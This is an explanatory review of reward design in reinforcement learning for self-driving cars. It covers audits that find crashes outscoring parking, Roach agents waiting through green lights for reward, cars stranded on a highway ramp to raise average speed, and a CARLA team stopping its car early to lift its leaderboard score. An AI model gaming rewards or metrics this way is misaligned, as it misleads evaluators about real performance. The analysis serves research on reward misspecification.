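The paper's appendix lists −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but that number omits the speed at impact. The formula beside it gives −2,342, and only this value reproduces the result the appendix then reports.

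The racing game needs separate treatment because its reward is essentially speed along the track, with no penalty for collisions, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to a video game. Without the game, six of eight reward functions fail the test.

Assuming the best possible reward before the crash raises the crashed drive's score, which makes a reward function more likely to fail the test. But in all seven failing cases, the crashed drive would still score higher than the parked car if the first half of the drive earned only a quarter of the assumed reward, or if the parked car scored 0 in every task. The auditors didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside their close study, but from reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

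*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that may drive into a stationary obstacle in its path because a long wait would lose more points than the collision. The roundabout paper's reward function deducts 1 point per second of waiting and 10 points for a collision, or 11 if the car also leaves its lane. A wait of more than about 11 seconds therefore loses more points than a crash.

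Abouelazm and colleagues also observe that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Three of the audited papers use the same penalty, 10 points. In the intersection task, that is ten times the reward for arriving. In the highway task, a car at top speed collects enough reward to offset the penalty in about a third of a second, assuming 30 steps per second. In the roundabout task, a car at the speed with the highest reward offsets it in about a fifth of a second.

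### How many crashes would be acceptable?

Even if a reward function scores a crash below staying parked, it can still score a very dangerous driver above a parked car. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox (2024), gives an example with 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values put the three outcomes in the right order, but a car that arrives in 90% of its drives and crashes in the other 10% averages 4 points, so it beats the parked car even though few people would want it on the road.

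The indifference point measures how much risk a reward function allows. It is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The remaining probability, 1 − p, is the break-even crash rate, at which driving scores the same on average as the slow, safe alternative of staying parked. In the lecture's example, p is 50/60, so driving outscores parking as long as the car crashes in fewer than one drive in six.

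The intersection paper comes out almost the same. A successful crossing earns 0.8 points, so p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, and the break-even crash rate is 16.5%. To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues count the driving done per collision. At the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) successful drives for each crash, and the crashed drive covers half a route:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

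For the intersection, that is 5.56 routes of about 20 metres each, or 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive, a successful drive scores −31.4 points, which gives a p of 0.962 and a break-even crash rate of 3.8%. With routes of 40 metres, the car could crash every 1.02 km and still match the parked car. The other seven reward functions have no such limit, because a car that crashes on every drive outscores a parked car.

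The audit compares these distances with estimates for American drivers, based on police-reported collisions. Its rough lower bar is a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash risk it estimates at 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, would accept a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as this driver. That implies the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision.

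The comparison is loose because police reports miss minor bumps, which makes people look safer than they are, and because a kilometre made up entirely of intersections is harder to drive than an average one. But neither problem comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000. A break-even rate of one crash in every six crossings also looks reckless without any conversion to distance.

The LeTS-Drive figure has its own weakness, because it depends on how long the parked car waits. The auditors deducted 0.1 points per step for 120 seconds, although running out of time didn't count as termination in the original task. For the highway paper, they instead gave a car that never sets out a return of 0. Under that rule, a parked car in LeTS-Drive would score higher than a perfect drive, so no crash rate would be low enough to justify driving. With the 120-second penalty, the same reward function justifies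 driving even with a crash every kilometre.

### Shaping rewards in the total

Shaping rewards, like low crash penalties, are a reason to distrust a return, because they combine points for how a car drives with points for what the drive achieves. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards and thought two more arguably did. The rewards and penalties applied to behaviour such as keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, changing lanes and steering straight. One paper's reward function penalised having the turn signal on.

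These habits often go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The racing paper reports that its cars took imperfect lines partly because the reward function kept them in the middle of the track.

The reward function in the paper with the separate motion planner shows how far shaping can distort a total. It gives 100 points for reaching the destination, plus points for distance from other vehicles. On a clear 1 km route at 60 km/h, the agent receives 550 points, 450 of them for spacing. The agent also chooses its own reference speed, so it can slow down without incurring the penalty for missing that speed. At 30 km/h the drive takes twice as long and collects twice the spacing points, which raises the return from 550 to about 999.

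Some shaping does not change how drives rank. In potential-based shaping, which Knox lists among the safe methods, the designer assigns each scene a number called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step. Over an undiscounted drive, these changes add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every possible ending has a potential of 0, shaping adds the same total to every drive from the same start. A bonus for every second in the lane centre may change the ranking.

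The ten papers that the auditors studied closely included eight of the 13 with clear shaping. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Only three reported return. Knox and colleagues also see a drawback in omitting return, since readers given only a crash rate can't tell whether the cars crashed because the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or because it maximised a bad one.

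### What it would take to keep return as the headline

Knox and colleagues propose defining the true reward first, using outcomes alone, and writing any shaping as a separate function. Papers would then report both the true return and the shaped return. Ranking drivers by return would be most justified under this approach, provided that the true return also matches the main performance metric. The true reward would make explicit how much saved time makes up for a crash, whereas readers given separate figures for speed and collisions must judge that themselves.

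Such a reward is hard to write, as the same paper found when it tried to define a few of the parts. One simple measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. The paper treats the second taxi as much better.

The parts of a reward function also need a common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money, and note that governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. They found no driving research that trained agents on such a reward.

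A realistic crash penalty would also make the return hard to measure. For the intersection task to allow at most one collision per 2,000 km, the drunk teenager's level, the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10, with the reward for arriving still at 1. A car that crashes once in every 1,000 crossings would then have a true mean return of about −179. But in a test of 100 crossings, it would have a 90% chance of not crashing at all, and its measured return would then be 0.8, the same as a perfect driver's. Testing with a realistic penalty therefore requires far more drives than testing with a small one, or some other way to estimate rare crashes.

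### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

One defence of small crash penalties is that large ones make learning impossible. An untrained agent crashes often. If the penalty for crashing is very large, the agent correctly learns that driving isn't worth the risk, so it stays still and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two ways to avoid it. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the collision penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the agent improves. The smaller early penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the agent finishes training on the true reward. They add that no fixed penalty suits a whole training run, because one mild enough to keep a beginner moving will be too mild for a competent driver.

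Their paper didn't test either approach on a driving task, and listed that as future work. Knox cites studies from 2020 and 2024 that fade out shaping during training. He also warns about software that clips rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 is cut to 1, the same size as a 1-point reward for arriving.

The objection is weak against using a strict penalty to rank agents, because researchers can train an agent with any penalty that gets it moving and then score it with the true one.

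### Tuning the reward until the car drives well

Penalties this low are easier to understand given how researchers choose them. The eight research teams in the audit that described their process all used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the weights and tried again. This tends to catch spectacular failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But it only shows that the reward function produced acceptable driving with one algorithm after a certain amount of training.

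For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then studied the consequences of this practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

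One study ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true scores of the agents trained on them. Changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm produced a ranking largely uncorrelated with the original, so a reward function that worked well in one setup could do badly in another.

They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward function. 68% wrote reward functions that were overfit to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote ones whose best policy didn't do the intended task. Many had judged how good each situation was by itself, without considering the total reward over an episode. The seven driving papers that ranked the crash above parking fit this pattern. A 10-point penalty looks severe beside a reward of 1 per step, but the step rewards add up to more than the penalty once an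 episode passes 10 steps.

A grid world is much simpler than a road, so these percentages don't carry over to driving research. But they raise a problem for papers that compare algorithms by return. If researchers tuned the reward function while working with algorithm A, a higher return for A than for B may partly reflect the tuning. Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error in designing shaping rewards, which are part of the training method. They also accept it when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted, provided the designers change the true reward only to match their new understanding.

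### Reward design since the audit

More recent reviews don't repeat the audit's tests. Delavari and colleagues cite 72 papers for a collision penalty and 38 for a term based on deviation from the lane centre or planned path, but they don't compare the size of the penalties with what a car can earn before it crashes. Their review pools older and newer papers, so it can't show whether crashing still earns more reward than staying parked in most newer ones. Some newer work uses simpler rewards instead of long lists of shaping terms. One example is CaRL, a driving agent described in the next section.

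The preference test uses a single pair of drives. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* extends the idea to a score that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of sets of possible outcomes matches a person's preferences between them. According to the paper, the score is only as reliable as the preferences people supply.

Language models have begun to take over the trial and error of designing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them based on how the trained agents perform. The tasks involve simulated robots, not cars. For walking and crawling, the researchers scored 67 trained policies with the simulator's built-in reward function. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference level, but two of the paper's authors rated videos of the robots and judged all nine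 unnatural. To check whether the training was at fault, the researchers scripted two robots by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

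## Cars that earned reward by standing still

Most of the audited reward functions gave a car that crashed halfway more points than one that never left its parking spot. A reward function can also make the opposite mistake and reward a car for not moving. Researchers have found this in a popular reward function for city driving in CARLA, and in a traffic simulation where cars earned reward by stopping on a ramp instead of joining the highway.

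### What the Roach reward pays for

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) introduced Roach, an agent that learned to drive in CARLA and then taught other agents to drive from camera images. Roach's reward at each decision is the sum of five terms.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus one-sixth of the gap between actual and desired speed in m/s |
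| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian (about 57 degrees) away from the route's direction |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering has changed by more than 0.01 since the last decision |
| Ending | −1 minus the car's speed for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign; −1 for straying over 3.5 m from the route or for staying below 0.1 m/s for over 90 seconds |

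The desired speed is 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road. Hand-written rules lower it towards 0 as the car approaches a hazard, such as a red light. A car therefore earns the full point both for driving at 6 m/s on a clear road and for standing at a red light.

Zhang and colleagues found that the speed term greatly helped training but acknowledged that its rules distort the driving. Roach slowed for cars in neighbouring lanes because the rules had treated them as obstacles during training. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the detection area missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

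### Why waiting through a green light pays

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach on a newer and harder version of the CARLA driving test and noticed that Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights. A picture from early in training, after about 2 million steps, shows the car at 0 m/s at a green light. They explain that lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green soon earns the full speed reward again once the light turns red. Waiting also carries no risk of a collision.

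Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and then red for 50, and the agent makes ten decisions a second, as it did in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments. A car standing straight in its lane earns 0 points per decision while the light is green, because it is 6 m/s below the desired speed, and 1 point per decision while the light is red, for a total of 500 points over the minute.

A mediocre driver that sets off when the light turns green might drive at 5 m/s, 0.2 m from the centre line and 0.05 radians off course, and keep adjusting the steering. It would earn 0.83 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.58 points per decision, or about 350 points over the minute if it met no other hazard. Waiting therefore earns more than mediocre driving but less than perfect driving, which would earn 600 points.

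Discounting makes waiting less attractive during training, because the ten seconds without reward come first. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, waiting is better only if the agent would otherwise average less than about 0.36 points per decision, or average 0.58 but crash within about ten seconds. An agent early in training could easily drive that badly. The 90-second rule on standing still limits how long a car can wait, although briefly moving faster than 0.1 m/s resets the timer.

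In many of the training runs, the agents eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the trained agents still approached them more slowly than usual. In one image sequence, the car slows from 4 to 3 m/s near a green light and speeds up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume the car was trying to catch the next red light.

The reward formula makes it plausible that the agent slowed down to catch red lights. Per decision, slowing from 4 to 3 m/s loses 0.17 points, while standing at a red light earns 0.33 points more than driving at 4 m/s. Five seconds of slow driving would make up the lost reward if they raised the chance of catching a 30-second red light by about 8 percentage points, or by about a third with discounting. But slowing down also makes it easier to stop if the light changes, and running a red light ends the episode with a penalty. The pictures can't show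 whether the agent had learned to catch red lights or to avoid running them.

### Red lights raise the total

In a test on a fixed route, the undiscounted return would reward red lights even more clearly. At any steady speed s up to 6 m/s on a clear road, the speed term is s/6 per decision. A drive of D metres takes D/s seconds, so with ten decisions a second the speed term adds up to

10 × (D/s) × (s/6) = 10D/6

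A car's driving speed does not change the total reward it collects over a given distance. Over 1 km, a car at 6 m/s and a car at 2 m/s both collect 1,667 points, although the slower one takes 500 seconds instead of 167. If either car then has to stop for 40 seconds at a red light, it collects another 400 points. Ranking by total reward would therefore place it above an equally good car that arrived while the light was green.

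On Roach's training routes, reaching a destination didn't end the episode, and driving faster earned more reward in a given time.

### A car that hardly learned to drive

Jaeger and colleagues also tested how a change in the training method affected results with the Roach reward and with their own simpler reward. PPO adjusts the agent's network in small updates, each based on a group of recorded steps called a mini-batch. A larger mini-batch makes each update less noisy and the work easier to divide among many processors.

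They trained five agents, each from a different random seed, for every combination of reward and mini-batch size, and tested each agent three times. They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the five agents.

| Training reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
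|---|---|---|
| Roach reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, agents trained on the Roach reward got stuck not driving at all on many routes. Standing still was a local optimum, so small changes to the policy lowered the reward even though a very different policy would have earned much more.

A car standing in the lane centre on a clear road earns no points for speed and loses none for position, heading or steering. Suppose it learns to accelerate to 3 m/s before it learns to steer. It gains 0.5 points for speed, but if it drifts 1 m off the centre line, points 0.3 radians off course and keeps changing its steering, it loses 0.9. Its reward falls from 0 to −0.4 per decision, and it will soon leave the route and end the episode. It would have to learn to accelerate and steer together to reach the 1 point per decision that good driving earns.

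By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches smooth out the random variation that might otherwise push an agent out of a local optimum. The agents may also have received too few updates. The researchers collected four times as many steps before each round of updates without increasing the total number of steps, so these agents received about a quarter as many updates. More training might have got them moving, but the agents trained on the simple reward had the same disadvantage and still improved.

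The table is weaker evidence that the simple reward trains better drivers in general. The best results for the two rewards are 34 and 38. With five agents per reward and this much variation among agents, a 4-point gap could be chance.

### Paying only for progress

The simple reward belongs to CaRL, the agent that Jaeger and colleagues went on to build. At each step it is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

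where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. The factors p₁, p₂ and so on are soft penalties. Each is 1 when the car behaves well and falls as low as 0 when it doesn't. For example, the factor for speeding falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit, and the factor for lane position falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the marking. Other factors cover driving in the wrong lanes, coming within a second of a predicted collision, and uncomfortable acceleration or turning.

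Major infractions end the episode. They include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for over 90 seconds. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 for everything else.

Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles in designing their reward. The total reward is finite because a route contains only 100 percentage points, so a car can't earn more by waiting at lights. The reward specifies what the car should achieve and leaves out hand-written rules about how to drive. The drive that maximizes the reward also maximizes the driving score.

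This removes the incentive to stand still but brings back the problem that Knox and colleagues found. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0, so CaRL's reward would fail their preference test. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that an untrained agent wouldn't be penalized for setting off.

If neither car incurs soft penalties, a slow car that always arrives earns 100 points in every drive, while a faster car earns 100 when it arrives and less when it crashes. The faster car can therefore match the slow car's average return only if it never crashes. It also earns nothing for the time it saves. Jaeger and colleagues list this among the limitations of their reward, but note that discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry during training.

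### The same best drive, but a different ranking

The third principle concerns only the best drive, so worse drives can still rank differently under CaRL's reward and the driving score. For the drives below, we assume that each collision multiplies the driving score by 0.65, the typical penalty factor that Jaeger and colleagues use in a rough calculation. We also assume that the route has no intersections, because the lane-centre penalty doesn't apply at them.

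| Drive | Return under CaRL's reward | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the route without a fault | 100 | 100 |
| Completes the route, always halfway between the lane centre and the marking | 50 | 100 |
| Hits a car at 80% of the route, then carries on to the end | 79 | 65 |
| Stops for good at 40% of the route | 40 | 40 |
| Hits a car at 20% of the route, then carries on to the end | 19 | 65 |

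Both measures give the faultless drive 100 points. The return ranks the drive with a late collision above the off-centre drive that hit nothing, and the driving score reverses that order. The measures also differ on whether an early collision is worse than getting stuck. Under the reward, the drive ends at the collision, but the driving score also counts what the car does afterwards.

Jaeger and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by training agents on the reward, ranking them by the driving score, and listing collisions separately.

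### CaRL's results

The final agent trained on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight graphics cards. The test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The final agent scored 64, averaged over three training runs. An earlier version, trained on 10 million steps with a mini-batch of 1,024, scored 31.

| Driver | How it works | Driving score | Route completion | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
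|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitates PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 0.97 | 2.55 |

CaRL's figure for vehicle collisions is about a seventh of Roach's, so its higher score reflects a real drop in crashes as well as further progress. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the reward. This Roach agent used its original training settings and a thirtieth as much data as CaRL, and an agent trained on the same reward with better settings had already scored 34. CaRL also saw much more of the road around it. The code for Think2Drive isn't public, so Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild it and guess some of its settings.

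PDM-Lite still has the highest driving score and half as many vehicle collisions as CaRL. It has an unusual advantage, because it has access to the type of staged hazard coming next and has special rules for some types. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. Some of CaRL's collisions happen when another car runs a red light and hits CaRL's car from behind, which CARLA counts as the agent's fault.

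### When standing still earns most of the points

Every drive in nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, lasts 15 seconds. Jaeger and colleagues found that under CaRL's original reward, agents drove aggressively to make progress quickly. A car that completed its route early had no more progress to earn, so it had little reason to avoid a crash. The researchers therefore gave progress 40% of the weight and added a bonus of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps that the car survived.

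A car that stops immediately and stays there now earns nearly 60 of the 100 available points. A car that completes half the route and crashes after 5 seconds earns about 40. The bonus works like the constant in Highway-Env's rescaling, and it makes the car that crashes score lower than the one that stands still.

A second version of CaRL's reward matched nuPlan's own score more closely. It combined progress, distance from a predicted collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A stationary car can earn 11 of the 16 parts, missing only those for progress. With this reward and twice as much training data, CaRL's nuPlan score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in replayed traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. In early experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because agents got stuck standing still.

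Jaeger and colleagues suggest that nuPlan agents avoid learning to stand still because they begin each drive at the recorded human driver's speed, and because replayed cars may hit an agent that stops. nuPlan's starting conditions hide a weakness in the reward. Jaeger and colleagues cite another team's earlier reward, which only penalized collisions and leaving the road. Under that reward, standing still would be the best policy in traffic that reacts to the agent. That team's agent learned to drive partly because it also imitated human drivers.

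### Cars that stopped on a highway ramp

Standing still can also raise a score that many cars share. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a simulated highway with an entry ramp. An agent controlled the acceleration of a few cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective was a short average commute, but they trained the agent to maximise a proxy, or substitute, for it, which was the average speed of all the cars.

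Researchers varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 across their experiments. Small networks learned to merge the controlled cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the ramp, so those cars never merged. Average speed went up because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room. But the average commute got much longer, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

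Stopping a few cars can raise average speed while lengthening the average trip. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 drive at 20 m/s, and a 1 km trip takes 50 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the 20 highway cars drive at 25 m/s and finish in 40 seconds. Average speed across all 22 cars rises from 20 to 22.7 m/s. But if we count the two stranded cars as taking 300 seconds, the average trip lengthens from 50 to 64 seconds. If we ranked agents by average speed, one that stranded the two cars would place above one that let them merge.

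At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply, so the change was hard to predict from smaller networks. Size didn't fully determine how a policy behaved, though. Pan and colleagues later assembled 23 policies for this task and labelled 7 of them problematic, after averaging the true reward over five simulated runs of each. They had left out any policy that was hard to classify, so 7 in 23 isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

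Average speed was one of four faulty rewards tested on traffic. Measuring speed only near the merge also led to worse results on the true objective, as did penalising lane changes too lightly, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not. In another traffic experiment, the agent had finer control over acceleration. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so anyone watching only the proxy would have missed the drop.

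### Later work on the same ramp

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured how bad the result could be. Their true reward was the negative of total commute time, so numbers closer to zero are better. The table gives the median of five training runs.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Model of ordinary human driving | −2.28 |
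| Trained on average speed, but kept close to human driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

By this measure, the agent trained on average speed did about 25 times worse than the human-driving model. Yet average speed had looked like a sensible proxy, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic contained almost no examples of high average speeds alongside long commutes. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true objective in this task, but they measured it on drives by their own agents.

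The third policy in the table lost points for reaching situations that are rare in human driving. This kept it from exploiting the loophole and roughly halved the loss relative to the human model. But that figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing it required the true reward. Another version of the penalty had a similar median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone very badly.

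Researchers still use the ramp as a test case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes it, with a true reward that favors short commutes and gentle acceleration. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses it to test whether language models can help write a reward function from a description of what people want. One of the paper's two target rewards for traffic is average speed, the proxy that failed in 2022. The other combines speed, safe following distances and gentle acceleration.

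Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the ranking score from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to compare how the new reward and the target reward ordered 500 simulated drives. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Given a description of the target, scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 when the target was average speed, but from −0.03 to 0.27 when it was the reward with several parts, even though some of the descriptions came from a language model that had read the target's code. The researchers chose this measure partly because training agents in these simulators takes a lot of computation, but also because it checks the order of all the drives instead of only the best ones.

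The reward function with several parts also has a possible loophole. It gives 0 points for a step with a collision, but a step without one can score below 0. If traffic is slow enough to earn only 0.2 points for speed, five controlled cars are following at half the safe distance and the average acceleration is 0.5, the step scores 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.45, which is lower than the score for a collision.

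A more direct remedy is to penalize the queue. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to control how quickly cars may enter a highway. Its reward adds up to 3 points for speed in three zones of the highway, subtracts up to 1 point as the ramp fills, and adds a steep penalty once the queue exceeds 90% of the ramp's capacity. An agent that held the queue just below that threshold would lose about 0.9 points, but it would gain 1.5 if this raised highway traffic from half speed to full speed. Keeping drivers waiting could therefore still increase its reward. The penalties depend on the length of the queue but not on how long anyone has been in it.

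## The CARLA Leaderboard: a driving score that rewarded stopping early

Researchers who distrust total episode reward can rank cars by a separate score. Jaeger and colleagues did this with CaRL, using the driving score from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which teams submit driving software and the organisers test it on secret routes. The driving score includes no speed bonus, points for lane position or reward per second. But until March 2025, a car that collided often could raise its score by parking partway along the route, and some of the leading teams programmed their cars to do so.

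### How the score works

As in the CaRL results, the driving score for a route is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, distance driven off the road doesn't count toward route completion. The penalty factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed number. Hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.60, so two such collisions reduce it to 0.36. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps this method and adds three infractions. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the multipliers with coefficients in a different formula.

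| Infraction | Multiplier in 1.0 | Multiplier in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | None | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Taking over 4 minutes to get past a blockage | None | 0.70 | 0.40 |
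| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | None | As low as 0.70 | Up to 0.40 |

The car can drive on after a collision, and its overall result is the average of its scores on all the routes.

Huang (2021), in *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two earlier CARLA tests that handled crashes differently. The 2017 test counted a drive as a success if the car arrived within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h, and it recorded collisions without stopping the drive. Its successor, NoCrash, ended the drive at any major collision. Huang used the Leaderboard for all experiments in the thesis, but argued that its driving score isn't a reliable proxy for good driving.

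Routes in version 1.0 were 1 to 2 km long. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024) reports that the best scores rose from under 10 in 2020 to nearly 80 in 2023. Version 2.0 then introduced 38 harder traffic scenarios and routes of about 10 km, and scores fell to single digits.

### Why stopping early paid

Suppose a car has n infractions of one type over a full route, spread evenly, and each multiplies the penalty factor by p. After a fraction x of the route, it has had nx infractions, so its score is

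100 × x × p^(nx)

Driving further raises x but lowers p^(nx). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

x = −1 / (n ln p)

If a car hits five vehicles per full route (n = 5) and each collision multiplies its score by 0.60 (p = 0.60), it scores 7.8 if it finishes the route but 14.4 if it stops 39% of the way through.

Stopping early can give a higher score because each collision removes a fixed share of the score, while each extra kilometre adds a smaller share than the last. If a car drives from 20% to 40% of the route with one collision, its route completion doubles and the collision multiplies its score by 0.6, so the score rises by 20%. If it drives from 80% to 100%, also with one collision, its route completion increases by only a quarter, so the score falls by 25%.

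Negative rewards would give a car in Highway-Env the same incentive to end its drive early.

Stopping early raises the driving score if a car would have more than about two vehicle collisions, 1.4 pedestrian collisions, or 4.5 stop-sign violations per route. At the best stopping point, the penalty factor is always 1/e, or about 0.37.

Real collisions come in whole numbers and at unpredictable moments. If they happen at random with a steady average rate, the mean penalty factor is e^(−n(1−p)x), which is higher than p^(nx). This weakens the incentive to stop early, but the car with five collisions per route would still do best to stop halfway, averaging 18.4 compared with 13.5 for finishing.

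### A team that stopped on purpose

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) published this argument in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* after using it in the 2024 CARLA Challenge. Their car, TF++ (TransFuser++), drives using camera and laser-scanner data. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that outscored CaRL, rather than from a reward function, but the Leaderboard scores every kind of driver the same way.

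Zimmerlin and colleagues combined all infractions with fixed multipliers into one number, I, the average penalty factor per kilometre. After a car completes a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its score is about 100 × x × I^(xL), which peaks at x = −1 / (L ln I). The official test routes averaged 10.295 km, so stopping early raises the score if I is below 0.907. A car whose only infractions are vehicle collisions falls below that threshold if it has more than one collision every 5.3 km.

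TF++ was far worse, with an I of about 0.43, equivalent to 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre. Under the formula, it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km, earning about 4.2, compared with about 0.02 for driving the whole route.

In the competition, the team set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. Zimmerlin says they chose a distance beyond 1.18 km because early results suggested that the secret routes had fewer staged hazards than the practice routes. Allowing for random collisions also gives about 1.5 km, if all the infractions were vehicle collisions. The team measured distance with the speed sensor because the simulated GPS was too noisy. The simulator ended the route once the car had stood still for 180 seconds, with no penalty beyond the lost distance.

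Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested early stopping on 20 public practice routes, averaging 12.4 km, in a simulated town called Town13. The figures below are means of three evaluations.

| Driver | Stops after about 1 km? | Route completion | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, trained on all towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TF++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
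| TF++, trained without Town13 | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TF++, trained without Town13 | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | No | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

Stopping early raised the driving score of the car trained on all towns from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better. A leaderboard reader would mistake this increase for a large improvement in driving.

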